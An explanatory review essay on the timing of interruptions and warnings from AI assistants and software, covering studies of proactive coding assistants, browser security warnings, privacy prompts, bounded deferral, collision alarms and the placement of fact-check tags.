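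Students made sense of each response faster with the proactive versions, in about 19 seconds compared with 34.5, but they did not finish the programs any faster. No version stepped in at random moments, so the experiment cannot show how much the timing rules helped. The rules are also hard to compare because the messages differed too. Help is obviously useful to a student who has just run a program and seen an error, but congratulations on finishing a block of code may not be.

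Pu and colleagues found that about a third of disruptions came while students were writing planned code, the largest share of any stage. But that stage also accounted for 38% of interactions. Debugging accounted for 26% of interactions and only 7% of disruptions, perhaps because students looking for a fault wanted help. By subtraction, more than half of the disruptions came while students were designing, analysing or tidying their code, which made up only about 30% of interactions. This fits the students' complaint that the assistant mistook thinking for being stuck. A pause in typing may therefore be the worst time to interrupt a programmer.

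### In developers' own projects

Professional developers working on their own projects may respond differently from students in a laboratory. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a proactive feature to a JetBrains code editor. It offered to suggest improvements to developers' code after a commit (when a developer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history), after a vague request to the AI, and after the developer had rejected an edit by the AI. Fifteen developers used the feature over five working days and completed the final survey.

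| Moment | Offers | Developers opened the suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
| After a vague request | 35 | 46% |
| After a rejected edit | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a rejected edit. One developer compared these offers to advertising. By contrast, a developer said that after a commit they were still thinking about whether the code was good. A commit resembles the large boundaries where Bailey and Iqbal found that workload fell, so the results fit the breakpoint hypothesis.

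However, the results would probably look similar even if workload played no part. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work has a reason to refuse more of it at any moment. Offers made after a commit also appeared in a corner of the screen, while the others appeared next to the cursor. And opening a suggestion doesn't mean following it, as only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions in the chat as reliable.

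Kuo and colleagues report that response rates held steady over the five days, while the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8. Developers may not have tired of the offers, or those who found the feature annoying may have stopped using it.

### While the agent is working

An agent that spends a minute or two on a request creates another kind of gap. While waiting, the user has no immediate next step, so a message might do little harm. Pu and colleagues interviewed agent users about waiting and also tested this idea. They built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made without being told to, along with ideas the user might explore. Users can also type questions into it without interrupting the agent.

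Sixteen people used agents to make short videos or simple web applications, once with Sidecar and once without. They waited 119 times, typically for a little over a minute. They spent 35% of the waiting time away from the agent's browser tab without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, their median rating for how fragmented their attention felt fell from 6 to 3 on a seven-point scale, but their median rating for mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5. One participant said that each suggestion led them to think a step ahead, and that the next one arrived before they had finished.

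Sidecar helped people catch mistakes early. One participant saw what kind of game the agent was building, realised they wanted something different, and stepped in before it finished. Warnings and clarifying questions are meant to achieve something similar. However, Pu and colleagues did not show people the same messages at other times, so their experiment cannot show that waits are better than other moments. People also chose whether to look at the panel. An early version made whole cards appear and disappear during waits, but the researchers dropped that design because it drew too much attention.

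While an agent is working, interrupting the user does little harm only if she is actually waiting for the result. If a finance manager has turned to the budget while the agent works on a report, a message about the report interrupts her budget work, even if the agent detects no activity from her.

### Detecting a breakpoint

Designers can sometimes identify breakpoints in advance. Adamczyk and Bailey did so by asking observers, and Iqbal and Bailey by measuring pupil size. *Examining the Effect of Interruptions at Different Breakpoints and Frequencies* (Powers and Scerbo, 2023) used hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal down into smaller goals and actions, to find coarse and fine breakpoints in a trip-planning task. Identifying breakpoints in advance works best when people do a task in much the same order each time. The software still has to detect where the user is in the task,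 and in the two experiments by Bailey and colleagues, a person watching the screen did this.

For open-ended work, software can look for actions that usually complete something, such as committing code, running a program, saving a file or sending a message. Sidecar similarly detects the start of a wait when the browser sends a request to the agent, and the end when the agent's response stops arriving. It holds back new suggestions while the user is typing to the agent. Its designers also tried using a language model to predict how long each wait would last, but the predictions were inaccurate and tended to be too long, so they instead had Sidecar release more suggestions as a wait went on.

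Inactivity is a much weaker signal, because a person who isn't typing may be resting, reading, stuck or thinking. Activity can also mislead, for example when a programmer pastes in a function and immediately begins adapting it. A system that reacts to these signals too readily will interrupt users while they are concentrating, while an overly cautious one will hold messages for longer than necessary, which matters most when they are urgent.

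If the dip in workload at a breakpoint lasts only half a second or a second, an assistant that starts composing its message when it detects the breakpoint will usually deliver it after the user has begun the next step. The assistant would do better to prepare the message beforehand and hold it until the breakpoint.

Detection does not have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose that software finds a low-workload boundary with probability p and otherwise interrupts at the worst kind of boundary. With the resumption lags that Iqbal and Bailey measured, the average lag in seconds would be:

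L = 2.06p + 6.69(1 − p)

Software that was right 70% of the time would produce an average resumption lag of about 3.4 seconds, compared with 5.66 seconds for random timing. Any accuracy above about 22% would be better than random timing. These figures come from only twelve people and leave out errors and annoyance. If people stay on guard against badly timed interruptions, as Bailey and Konstan suspect, each mistake also does harm that the resumption lag does not measure.

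The finance manager's agent may not have the signals it needs. If it runs in a browser and she is working on the budget in a separate program, it can detect that she has left its tab but not that she is halfway through a row. To wait for a breakpoint in the budget, it would need access to her activity in that program, or an operating system that could hold its question until she finished the row. Without either, it can show a badge and let her choose the moment.

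## When do people heed a warning?

The finance manager is typing comments when a panel opens to warn her that her attachment contains customers' names. The panel may make her lose her train of thought. She may also close it without taking in the warning, because she is holding the rest of a sentence in mind. In *More Harm Than Good?*, Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016) studied this second problem, how being busy with a primary task impairs people's response to an interruption. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the harm to the primary task.

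### Why easy tasks interfere with each other

Dual-task interference is the loss of performance when two tasks compete for the same attention or memory. It happens even when both tasks are simple and a person could physically do them together. Psychologists explain it with two main models.

In the capacity-sharing model, people divide a limited mental capacity among their tasks. The manager can think about the warning while composing her sentence, but only with the capacity left over from the sentence. In the bottleneck model, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time. If composing a sentence and judging a warning need the same operation, one of them is delayed or done less well. She might also switch to the warning but put little effort into it because she expects to go straight back to her comments.

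If people divide their capacity between tasks, she should handle a warning better during routine typing than during a hard calculation. If there is a strict bottleneck, it matters more whether the mental operation she needs for the warning is free at that moment. Both models predict that she will handle the warning better once she has finished typing. Jenkins and colleagues based their predictions on both models and did not try to decide between them.

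### Warnings in a brain scanner

In the first experiment, 24 people learned which app permissions were acceptable and which were malicious, repeating a quiz until they got every answer right. They then lay in a brain scanner and saw 54 warnings, modelled on those the Chrome browser shows when someone installs an add-on. They had to reject any warning that listed a malicious permission and accept the rest, with about seven seconds for each.

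For a third of the warnings, people first studied a seven-digit code for five seconds, and the warning appeared while they were trying to remember it. For another third, they picked the code out of a list before the warning appeared. The remaining warnings came without any code to remember.

People responded wrongly to 22.9% of warnings during the memory task, 8.8% of those just after it, and 7.4% of those shown alone. Jenkins and colleagues call these errors "disregard", although someone who tries to recall the list and fails has not ignored the warning. Their statistical tests treated all responses as independent, even though each person responded to 18 warnings of each kind, so the tests may overstate how certain the result is. Still, the error rate was more than twice as high during the task as after it.

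The scans focused on the medial temporal lobe, a region that helps people recall facts and events, such as which permissions were malicious. This region was less active when a warning interrupted the memory task than when a warning came alone. When the warning came just after the task, the region was about as active as it was for a warning alone.

People whose activity dropped more during the memory task tended to show a larger increase in mistakes compared with warnings alone. The size of the drop accounted for about 27% of the variation in that increase. This fits the idea that the code kept people from recalling what they had learned, but a correlation among 24 people can't establish it. The participants were also unusually well trained, and they saw 54 security warnings in an hour, far more than most computer users do.

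### Nine moments in a browser

The second experiment was more realistic. Jenkins and colleagues recruited 856 Chrome users in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a dollar each for about six minutes' work. The participants thought they were only helping to build an archive of videos. They watched a 30-second commercial, went to a second website and summarised the commercial in at least 25 words. After a ten-second wait while the site "processed" the video, they received a code they had to enter on another page to get paid.

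Each person saw one message from the Chrome Cleanup Tool, a real Chrome feature that offered to remove unwanted software. The researchers randomly assigned people to see it at one of nine moments, with 94 to 97 people for each. They counted the message as disregarded if someone clicked neither "Run Chrome Cleanup Tool" nor "Dismiss".

| When the message appeared | People who disregarded it |
|---|---|
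| While waiting for a page to load | 22.1% |
| While waiting for the site to process the video | 24.5% |
| After the video | 43.8% |
| When the first page loaded | 44.8% |
| On switching to the second website | 46.3% |
| While moving the mouse to close the window | 74.5% |
| While typing the summary | 77.9% |
| During the video | 79.4% |
| While transferring the payment code | 87.2% |

On average, people disregarded the message 36% of the time at the first five moments, which Jenkins and colleagues had predicted would be good ones, and 80% of the time at the other four. Even the highest rate among the first five was much lower than the lowest rate among the other four. People who responded at the good moments also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers take as a sign that they were reading the message.

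Showing the message between activities helped, but people disregarded it about half as often when it appeared while they were waiting with nothing to do. The wording may have contributed to this difference. The message asked whether Chrome was crashing, according to a reader who quoted it in the comments on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Research on the Timing of Security Warnings* (2016). That question would seem more relevant to someone whose page had just taken several seconds to load.

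The message stayed on the screen until people responded or closed the page, so those who first saw it ten seconds into the video could still have responded when the video ended. But 79% of them never did, compared with 44% of people who first saw it when the video ended. Leaving a badly timed message on the screen does not seem to make up for the bad timing.

These figures measure whether people responded to the message, which includes more than heeding it. Jenkins and colleagues counted "Dismiss" as a response because some people in a pilot test had clicked it after suspecting that the message itself was malware. Those people had thought about the message, but dismissing it did not remove any unwanted software. The published rates do not show how many people ran the tool at each moment, so better timing may have increased heeding by less than it increased responses.

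### Checking the press figures

*Why We Disregard Security Warnings* (2016), a press release from Brigham Young University, where most of the researchers worked, accurately reports three of these results: 74% of people ignored the message while closing a window, 79% during a video and 87% while transferring a code. The release also says that "up to 90 percent" of users disregard badly timed warnings, but no moment in the experiment reached 90%. That figure seems to be 87.2% rounded up.

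The release is more misleading when it lists uploading files among the bad times for a warning. The closest moment in the experiment was the wait while the site processed the video, which was one of the best times to show one. Schneier repeated the passage in his post.

Some readers of that post worried that Google had influenced the research. Anthony Vance, one of the researchers, replied that Google had given the team a research award, but not to study this problem. He wrote that Google engineers had helped choose the moments to test, but that the team had otherwise run and analysed the experiment independently. When a reader complained that the message hardly sounded like a security warning, Vance answered that its mild wording made the results more convincing, because timing had helped anyway. But people might have heeded a more alarming message even while typing, in which case its timing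 would matter less.

Jenkins and colleagues recommend delaying only messages that are important but do not require immediate attention, such as reminders to update software or back up files. A browser may need to warn someone about an insecure connection before they enter a password, even if they are busy.

### When the message is relevant

Another reader of Schneier's post pointed out that the findings seemed to conflict with the usual advice to give people privacy information just when they need it. Vance agreed. *Informing Users* (2022), which examines privacy notifications on social networks, argues that a notification is useful only if it is relevant to what the user is doing. People may best understand why an app wants their location when they are looking for a nearby bus stop, but they are also busy at that moment.

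Rebecca Balebako tested the timing of privacy notices in two experiments, which the US Federal Trade Commission describes in *Putting Disclosures to the Test* (2016). People used a quiz app on their own phones in one experiment and in a computer simulation in the other. Each person saw a privacy notice either before downloading the app or while using it, and later answered questions about the notice from memory. In both experiments, people who saw the notice before downloading were significantly less likely to answer correctly. The Commission's summary does not give the size of the difference.

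In *Timing is everything?* (2009), Egelman, Tsai and colleagues varied when online shoppers in a laboratory saw icons showing how well each website protected privacy. The timing affected how much extra shoppers would pay to buy from a more private site, though it mattered less for those willing to look at several sites. Unlike Balebako's memory test, this experiment measured whether the information changed what people did.

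In *Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021), 473 people used realistic imitations of phone apps. Each person tried four apps, and each app asked for permission to use something such as the camera or the user's location. Two asked as soon as they opened, and two asked when the user reached the feature that needed access. One app in each pair also briefly explained why it needed the permission.

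| When the app asked | Explanation | Estimated share granting access |
|---|---|---|
| On opening | No | 74% |
| When the feature needed it | Yes | 92% |

Asking for access at the relevant moment multiplied the odds that people granted it by 1.48, and giving an explanation multiplied them by 2.73. Asking at that moment also made people feel better informed, but only when there was no explanation. Someone who has just tapped a button to record a voice message can guess why the app wants the microphone, while an explanation provides the same information at any time.

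A higher grant rate does not necessarily mean better decisions. A person who refuses access may be protecting their privacy, so the 92% grant rate could be better for an app's developer than for its users. Differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in decisions, more than timing and explanations did. When asked what the explanations had said, people gave unrelated answers 45% of the time.

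These results do not contradict the browser experiment. The imitation apps stopped at the permission request, and people gave their decisions in a questionnaire afterwards, so they were not trying to finish anything else while deciding. Elbitar and colleagues therefore measured the benefit of asking at a relevant moment with little of the interference from a real task. In practice, the best moment may be when the message is relevant but the person has briefly paused, such as while a map loads.

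### Chrome's quieter prompts

Google's own studies of Chrome are far larger, but they didn't test timing. In *Shhh...be quiet!*, Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues (2021) examined more than 800 million responses to prompts in which websites ask for permission to send notifications. The responses came from more than 300 million copies of the browser over ten days in March 2020. People granted permission only 10% of the time on computers and 21% on Android phones. Phone users had to choose "Allow" or "Block" before they could continue browsing, whereas computer users could leave the prompt unanswered. That may explain part of the difference, but the two groups may also differ in how much they want notifications.

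The researchers then tested a quieter prompt with a crossed-out bell that people could click if they wanted notifications. The experiment covered more than 40 million users and 100 million prompts. The quieter prompt reduced unnecessary actions on prompts by up to 30%, while the rate at which people granted permission changed by less than 5%.

Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues (2024) explain in *Don't Interrupt Me* that Chrome used the quieter prompt for websites whose requests people rarely granted, for people who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days, and for people who had chosen it in their settings. The experiment shows that Chrome could make many unwanted requests less intrusive without losing many wanted ones. Chrome did not wait for a better moment to show the prompt, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether people respond better to a request after finishing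 a page than while reading it.

The Chrome team later developed a machine-learning system to decide when to use the quieter prompt. Mozilla's Firefox browser does restrict timing, letting a website ask for permission to send notifications only within five seconds of a user's interaction with the page (Harbach, 2024). The assumption is that a request is more likely to be relevant just after someone clicks or types. But an interaction can also be the start of a task, so the rule could make a request more relevant but harder to attend to.

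According to Bilogrevic and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues varied the timing of phone notifications in an experiment and found that people dealt with them faster, and completed more of them, when they arrived between tasks. This supports the browser experiment's main result in a different setting.

### Warnings from an AI system

None of these experiments tested warnings inside a chatbot or coding agent. The trials of proactive programming assistants come closer, but they measured whether programmers engaged with offers of help. A programmer who ignores a suggestion to tidy some code might still stop for a warning that an agent is about to delete it.

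The waits in the browser experiment were also shorter than many waits for AI agents. People waited six seconds for the page to load and ten for the site to process the video, so they had little time to start anything else. The low rates at which people ignored the warnings may therefore apply only to the first few seconds after the finance manager sends a request, before she turns to the budget.

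For the warning about customers' names, however, even a few seconds after sending may be too late, because the agent already has the file. If the software shows the warning when she clicks "send", before it transmits anything, she will have finished typing and can still remove the file. The browser experiment suggests that she would be more likely to respond then than in the middle of a sentence. To test whether she would also be more likely to heed the warning, researchers could show it to some users while they type and to others when they click "send", and count how many in each group remove the file.

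## How long can a warning wait?

Suppose the finance manager's agent already has the file with customers' names and will pass it to an outside service at some point. She is in the middle of a budget calculation and may well ignore a warning that appears now, but one that appears at her next breakpoint might come too late.

### A break-even point

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose she heeds the warning with probability 0.2 if it appears now and 0.6 if it appears at her next breakpoint. Let q be the probability that the agent passes on the file before she gets there. A warning now prevents the harm 20% of the time. A later warning prevents it only if it arrives in time and she heeds it, so waiting is better when:

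0.6(1 − q) > 0.2

That is true whenever q is below two thirds. If the agent is equally likely to pass on the file at any moment in the next minute, she should get the warning at her breakpoint as long as it is less than 40 seconds away.

The limit depends heavily on how bad the present moment is for a warning. If she heeded half the warnings that appeared during a calculation, waiting would be better only when q was below one sixth, or when the breakpoint was less than ten seconds away.

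Showing the warning now and leaving it on screen until she is free would probably not help much, judging by the browser experiment. A better option, where the software allows it, is to stop the agent from passing on the file until she answers. Then q is zero, and waiting only delays the agent.

### Putting a price on an alert

The example leaves out the harm of disrupting her calculation. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) put the harms of interruption and delay on a single scale. They used expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total.

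Their software estimates what a person is doing from clues such as her calendar, sounds in her office and her use of the mouse and keyboard. Each possible state of attention has its own cost of interruption. The software also estimates how urgent the message is and when she would have found it without an alert. If delay costs the same amount every minute, the calculation is:

net value of an alert = (expected loss per minute × minutes until she would have looked anyway) − expected cost of interrupting her

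Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a message has a 10% chance of being urgent. Each minute of delay does 20 units of harm if it is urgent and none if it isn't, so the expected harm is 2 units per minute. She would next check on the agent in 15 minutes, so an alert now prevents 30 units of expected harm. There is a 70% chance that she is concentrating and a 30% chance that she is between tasks. An interruption does 40 units of harm in the first case and 5 in the second, so its expected harm is 29.5 units and the alert is only just worthwhile. If the software detected that she was concentrating, it should not interrupt her.

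Horvitz and colleagues also considered combining messages. Putting three such messages in one alert would save 90 units and probably cause much less than three times the disruption of a single-message alert. They caution that adding up the savings this way overstates the benefit when the messages concern the same thing.

The model assumes that people take in the information in an alert, but they often disregard warnings. To use the model for safety, designers would have to multiply the benefit of a warning by the chance that the user heeds it. In the first example, if the harm amounts to 100 units and interrupting her calculation sets her back 6, a warning now is worth 0.2 × 100 − 6 = 14 units. Waiting is then better if q is below about 77%, compared with 67% when the interruption was assumed to have no downside.

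The danger itself may also be uncertain. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out how confident a system should be before it acts, using the example of LookOut, a program that read people's emails and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing when a meeting seemed unlikely, asked the user when the likelihood was moderate, and opened the calendar when it was high. The more deeply the user was concentrating on other work, the higher the likelihood had to be before LookOut acted.

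The same reasoning applies to the manager's warning. A warning in the middle of her calculation does 6 units of harm whether or not the danger is real, and prevents an average of 20 if it is. The software should therefore warn her only if the probability of danger is at least 30%. At a breakpoint, if an interruption does only 1 unit of harm and a warning of real danger prevents 60, the threshold falls below 2%. The same evidence may therefore be too weak to justify an interruption now but strong enough a minute later.

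### Waiting, but with a deadline

Under a policy called bounded deferral, software holds a message until the person is free or a deadline arrives, whichever comes first. Achlioptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how to set the deadline. The expected cost of setting it at time t is:

W(t) = (c + f(t)) g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ −g′(s) f(s) ds

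Here c is the loss from interrupting a busy person, f(t) is the loss from delaying the message by t, and g(t) is the probability that she is still busy at that time. The first part of the formula applies if she is still busy at the deadline, so she bears both losses. The second part applies if she becomes free at an earlier time s, so she bears only the loss from the delay.

The rule is simpler if she has the same chance, λ, of becoming free in every second. Waiting another second is then worthwhile as long as the message loses less value than λc, the chance that she becomes free multiplied by the harm this would avoid. Suppose an interruption does 40 units of harm and a busy person becomes free after 40 seconds on average. Waiting is then worth 1 unit per second, so a message that loses half a unit per second can wait until she is free, however long that takes. A message that loses nothing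 for a minute and 5 units per second after that should have a deadline of one minute.

Some messages are best sent at once. Achlioptas and Horvitz allow for this in their general analysis, but they also offer a short test that assumes delay does little harm at first. That assumption fails for a warning about harm that has already begun, so designers of such warnings should compare the harm from waiting with the disruption from an immediate alert.

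Deadlines can be short if people are rarely busy for long. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined three days of computer logs from 113 Microsoft employees. The employees had set rules for when the software should count them as busy, based on which program they were using and whether anyone was talking nearby. The 4,803 busy spells lasted 43 seconds on average, and the great majority ended within two minutes.

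The average message would wait longer than those 43 seconds suggest, because a message that arrives at random is more likely to land in a long spell than a short one. The standard deviation was 52 seconds, so the average wait would be about 53 seconds:

average wait = (43² + 52²) / (2 × 43) ≈ 53

A spell could also end because someone switched programs mid-thought, so some of these "free" moments were probably poor breakpoints.

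Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani then compared a week of two employees' emails with the times when the employees were busy. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have cut the number that arrived at busy times from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to 0 for the other. The researchers calculated these figures from logs and nobody received the delayed alerts, so we don't know whether the employees would have worked better or missed anything important.

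### The useful window

Bounded deferral requires an estimate of how quickly a message loses its value. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) derives this from recordings of people helping each other. Its benchmark tests AI systems that watch a person through a head-mounted camera and guide them by voice through a physical task, such as making coffee. It draws on 115 sessions in which a human instructor gave this guidance remotely.

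For each unprompted remark by an instructor, annotators marked three moments: the first sign that help may be needed, the point when there is enough evidence to justify speaking, and the last moment when the remark would still be useful. The useful window runs from the first moment to the third, and a remark made at the second gets the full score.

Suppose someone making coffee reaches towards the salt instead of the sugar. Four seconds later they are clearly going to use it, and ten seconds after that they put it in the cup. The times are invented, but the scores follow the benchmark's formula.

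| When the system speaks | Timing score |
|---|---|
| At the first sign | 0.30 |
| 2 seconds later | 0.83 |
| At 4 seconds, when the evidence is sufficient | 1.00 |
| At 9 seconds | 0.84 |
| At 13 seconds | 0.40 |
| At 14 seconds, when the salt goes in | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues fitted this formula to three researchers' ratings of six possible timings for each of 79 remarks. The scores therefore reflect when a remark seemed appropriate, which may differ from when it would prevent the most mistakes. The curve also has the same shape for a wrong ingredient and a dangerous one, although most people would more readily forgive an early warning about a burn than one about salt.

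Current models do very badly at unprompted remarks. All five systems scored below 0.07 out of 1 in both sets of recordings, while the human instructors scored 0.92 and 0.88. The comparison favors the instructors, because the annotators set the time windows around the instructors' own remarks. A system also scores zero for a well-timed remark if its content is wrong.

Zhao and colleagues told some systems when to speak, to separate the two kinds of failure. In one set of recordings, this raised the score of Google's Gemini 3.8 Live from 0.06 to 0.26. Also telling it what had just happened raised the score to 0.35. Poor timing was therefore a large part of the problem, but the model usually failed even when told when to speak.

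Speaking more often also raises the score. In the same recordings, a version of the researchers' own agent that made about 15 unprompted remarks a minute scored 0.12, while a version that made about one scored 0.05. But only 2% of the first version's remarks were correct and well timed, compared with 7% of the second's, so most people would probably soon stop listening to the first.

A system needs more than breakpoints to decide when to speak. In sessions where people worked at their own pace, instructors said nothing after 70% of completed steps, and only 13% of completed steps required a remark.

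### Breaking in while someone is talking

A warning may sometimes be useful only if it comes before a person has finished a sentence. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. In the safety condition, a synthetic voice describes doing something dangerous, such as typing an address into a GPS while driving. To pass the timing test, a model must start speaking at least one second before the voice stops and say more than three words. Dong and colleagues count a later start as ordinary overlap between two speakers.

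Each model was tested on 200 of these cases. Moshi, an open model, interrupted on time in 92 and Raon-SpeechChat in 72. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 did so in 12 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime in one. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice never interrupted on time.

Moshi's lead on the timing test overstates how well it warns people, because a model passes even if it interrupts before the speaker has mentioned any danger. More than half of Moshi's interruptions began before the danger was recognisable, and Raon-SpeechChat typically spoke more than five seconds too soon. To pass a second test, the model then had to identify the risk and explain it or suggest something safer. None of the interruptions by Moshi, Raon-SpeechChat or GPT-Realtime-2.1 passed.

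The models that almost never interrupted were mostly very good at waiting. GPT-Realtime-2.1, Gemini and Grok stayed silent at least 98% of the time when a user was still speaking or had only paused, compared with 52% for Raon-SpeechChat. Waiting for the end of a turn is polite in most conversations, but a model that always waits cannot interrupt to prevent an accident.

A model that fails the one-second rule might still give a useful warning after the sentence ends, if the speaker has not yet reached for the GPS. The benchmark measures whether models interrupt speech, but does not record whether a warning would have come before the accident.

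### Early and late collision warnings

Research on driving connects the timing of a warning to the harm it is meant to prevent. In *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002), 120 people drove a realistic simulator, believing their job was to judge its realism. Now and then a voice asked them to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared on a display. On two of these occasions, pressing the button also made the car ahead brake to a stop.

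For one group of drivers, a warning system sounded an alarm and lit an icon soon after the car ahead began to brake. A second group got the same warning about 1.2 seconds later, and a third group got no warning.

| | Early warning | Late warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time from braking ahead to warning | 0.15 s | 1.34 s | |
| Average time until driver released the accelerator | 1.35 s | 2.10 s | 2.21 s |
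| Emergencies that ended in a collision | 8.8% | 22.5% | 45.5% |

The late warning halved the collision rate, and the early one cut it by about four fifths. Neither warning made drivers brake harder or move their foot to the brake faster. In a further experiment, a louder alarm had no consistent effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that the warning worked only by bringing people's attention back to the road. In *Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior* (2002), McGehee, Brown and colleagues also found that timing mattered when the vehicle ahead was stationary.

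A driver about to crash is an extreme case of the trade-off. The warning interrupted a counting task that hardly mattered, and the harm was seconds away, so there was no reason to wait for a breakpoint in the counting. The experiment shows how much an earlier warning can help when waiting has no benefit.

### The price of warning early

An early warning has to rely on weaker evidence. A fraction of a second after the car ahead starts braking, a system can't determine whether that car will stop or only slow down. The early system in the simulator was also designed on the assumption that its driver would brake gently and so need more room. On a real road, both the weaker evidence and this assumption would cause more false alarms.

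The experiment did not measure this drawback. Drivers used the system for only about half an hour and met far more emergencies than they would on a real road. Lee and colleagues warn that repeated nuisance alarms could make drivers distrust the system and greatly reduce its benefit. Some drivers seemed not to comply with the warnings even in the simulator.

Their collision rates allow a rough estimate of how much distrust it would take. Suppose that nuisance alarms led some drivers to ignore the early warning entirely, so that they crashed as often as drivers with no warning, while the late warning kept its full effect. If h is the share of drivers who still responded as they did in the simulator, the early warning would lose its advantage when:

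8.8h + 45.5(1 − h) = 22.5

This gives h ≈ 0.63. The early warning would do worse than the late one if more than about 37% of drivers stopped responding to it.

The cause of an unwanted alarm may matter too. Lees and Lee's *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* distinguishes false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary alarms, which respond to a situation the driver can see but does not consider dangerous. If the finance manager were warned about customers' names in a file that contains none, that would be a false alarm. The warning would be unnecessary if the file contained names but she had permission to share it. She can understand why the unnecessary warning appeared, but she may still learn to dismiss the next one unread.

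Horvitz and colleagues' formula would leave out this damage because it evaluates each alert separately. A warning that looks worthwhile by itself may make her less likely to heed a more important one next week. Designers could count that loss as part of the harm of interrupting her, but they would first have to measure how quickly her trust falls.

Designers can also make alarms depend on whether the person is paying attention. A report published by the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, describes systems that track drivers' gaze to reduce nuisance alerts or warn distracted drivers earlier. It cites a study of real driving in which the driver was not paying attention to the road in 13 of 14 collisions with a vehicle ahead. Attentive drivers in the simulator also benefited from warnings, but those emergencies were unusually severe.

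The University of Michigan's *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?* describes a different approach. Researchers measured when people brake at the last moment, then timed the alert to come after most attentive drivers would have braked but early enough to avoid a crash. Most people who had noticed the danger would therefore never hear the alarm.

The equivalent for the finance manager would be a warning just before the agent passes on the file, shown only if she has not removed the names by then. It would spare her a warning about a problem she was already going to fix. But it would leave her very little time to respond, so it would be safe only if the software could hold the file back while she read it.

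## Should a check on an AI answer come before, with or after it?

A warning about an AI's answer can come early or late relative to the answer, as well as to the user's work. Suppose the finance manager asks why travel spending rose, and the agent answers, in part, that hotel prices went up 14% over the summer. A separate fact-checking program finds no support for that figure. The software could warn her before she reads the answer, put a label beside the figure, or correct the answer after she reads it.

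A check could use the same wording before, with or after an AI answer. The best evidence on whether its position matters comes from experiments with news headlines, not AI answers.

### True and false tags on headlines

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, ran two nearly identical experiments with 2,683 people in total. Participants rated the accuracy of 36 social media headlines, half true and half false, on a scale from 1 to 4. One group saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, another alongside it, and a third just after reading and rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

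| When the tag appeared | Change in misclassified headlines a week later |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | Up 6.6% in one experiment, down 5.7% in the other |
| Alongside it | Down 8.6% |
| After it | Down 25.3% |

The effects on average ratings were small. Tags after the headline lowered belief in false headlines by 0.12 points on the four-point scale, compared with 0.08 for tags alongside, and the difference could be due to chance. Tags after the headline were clearly better than tags alongside only for true headlines, which people became more willing to believe. So a designer who only wants to flag falsehoods has less reason to put the flag last than you might expect from the 25.3% figure.

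Brashier and colleagues attribute the result to the effect of feedback on memory. Someone who rates a headline and then sees the tag finds out whether they were right. Earlier research suggests that people remember a correction especially well when they were confident of the wrong answer, and also remember being right when they had only guessed. Someone who sees the tag first doesn't have to guess, and may barely read a headline they already know to be false.

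Given this result, Brashier and colleagues favor the view that people go on believing things after a correction because they remember both the claim and its correction, and the correction fades. If people simply refused to revise their beliefs, tags before the headline should have worked best, because there would have been no belief to revise.

However, the experiments did not separate the timing of the tag from the act of making a judgment. People who saw the tag last had already rated the headline, while the others knew the answer when they rated it. Brashier and colleagues accept that the advantage might shrink for people who scroll past headlines without judging them. Many people probably skim AI answers without judging them too.

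### Later experiments

Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021), in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, got a different result. They showed people 12 true headlines and three they had made up, and put strongly worded warnings only on the false ones. One group had to click through a warning that covered the headline, another saw the warning underneath the headline, and a third saw the warning on the next page, after rating the headline. The analysis covered the 418 people who completed both this session and a second one two weeks later.

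In the first session, people warned before seeing the false headlines believed them much less than people who had not yet been warned, by 1.28 points on a five-point scale for headlines that suited their politics and 0.73 for headlines that didn't. Two weeks later, the groups warned before and after the headline no longer differed reliably, but the group warned beforehand believed the false headlines slightly less than the group that had seen the warning underneath. When people finally sorted the headlines into true and false, they marked an average of 1.36 of the three false ones as true, and the position of the warning made no detectable difference.

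The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Grady and colleagues did not tag true headlines, where Brashier and colleagues found the clearest advantage for tags shown after the headline over tags shown alongside it. With about 140 people in each group, Grady's study could also have missed effects as small as those in Brashier's. But its results at two weeks slightly favoured warning first, so they don't support correcting last. Everyone in the study saw warnings, so it can't show whether any of them still helped after two weeks.

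More recent work supports correcting afterwards. In the four experiments in *Timing Matters* (2026), 3,066 people rated how much they trusted statements about the Russo-Ukrainian war. Factual corrections given after people had seen the disinformation worked best, according to *What Really Works Against Disinformation*, a Prague University of Economics and Business news item about the research.

### A week later or within a minute

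Correcting afterwards may be wrong for the finance manager, even if it is best for memory. Brashier and colleagues measured what people believed a week later, so it did no harm if participants briefly believed a false headline before the tag appeared. The manager, however, may paste the 14% into a report before she sees the correction. The first session of Grady and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to her because it measured belief before and after a warning at the point of reading.

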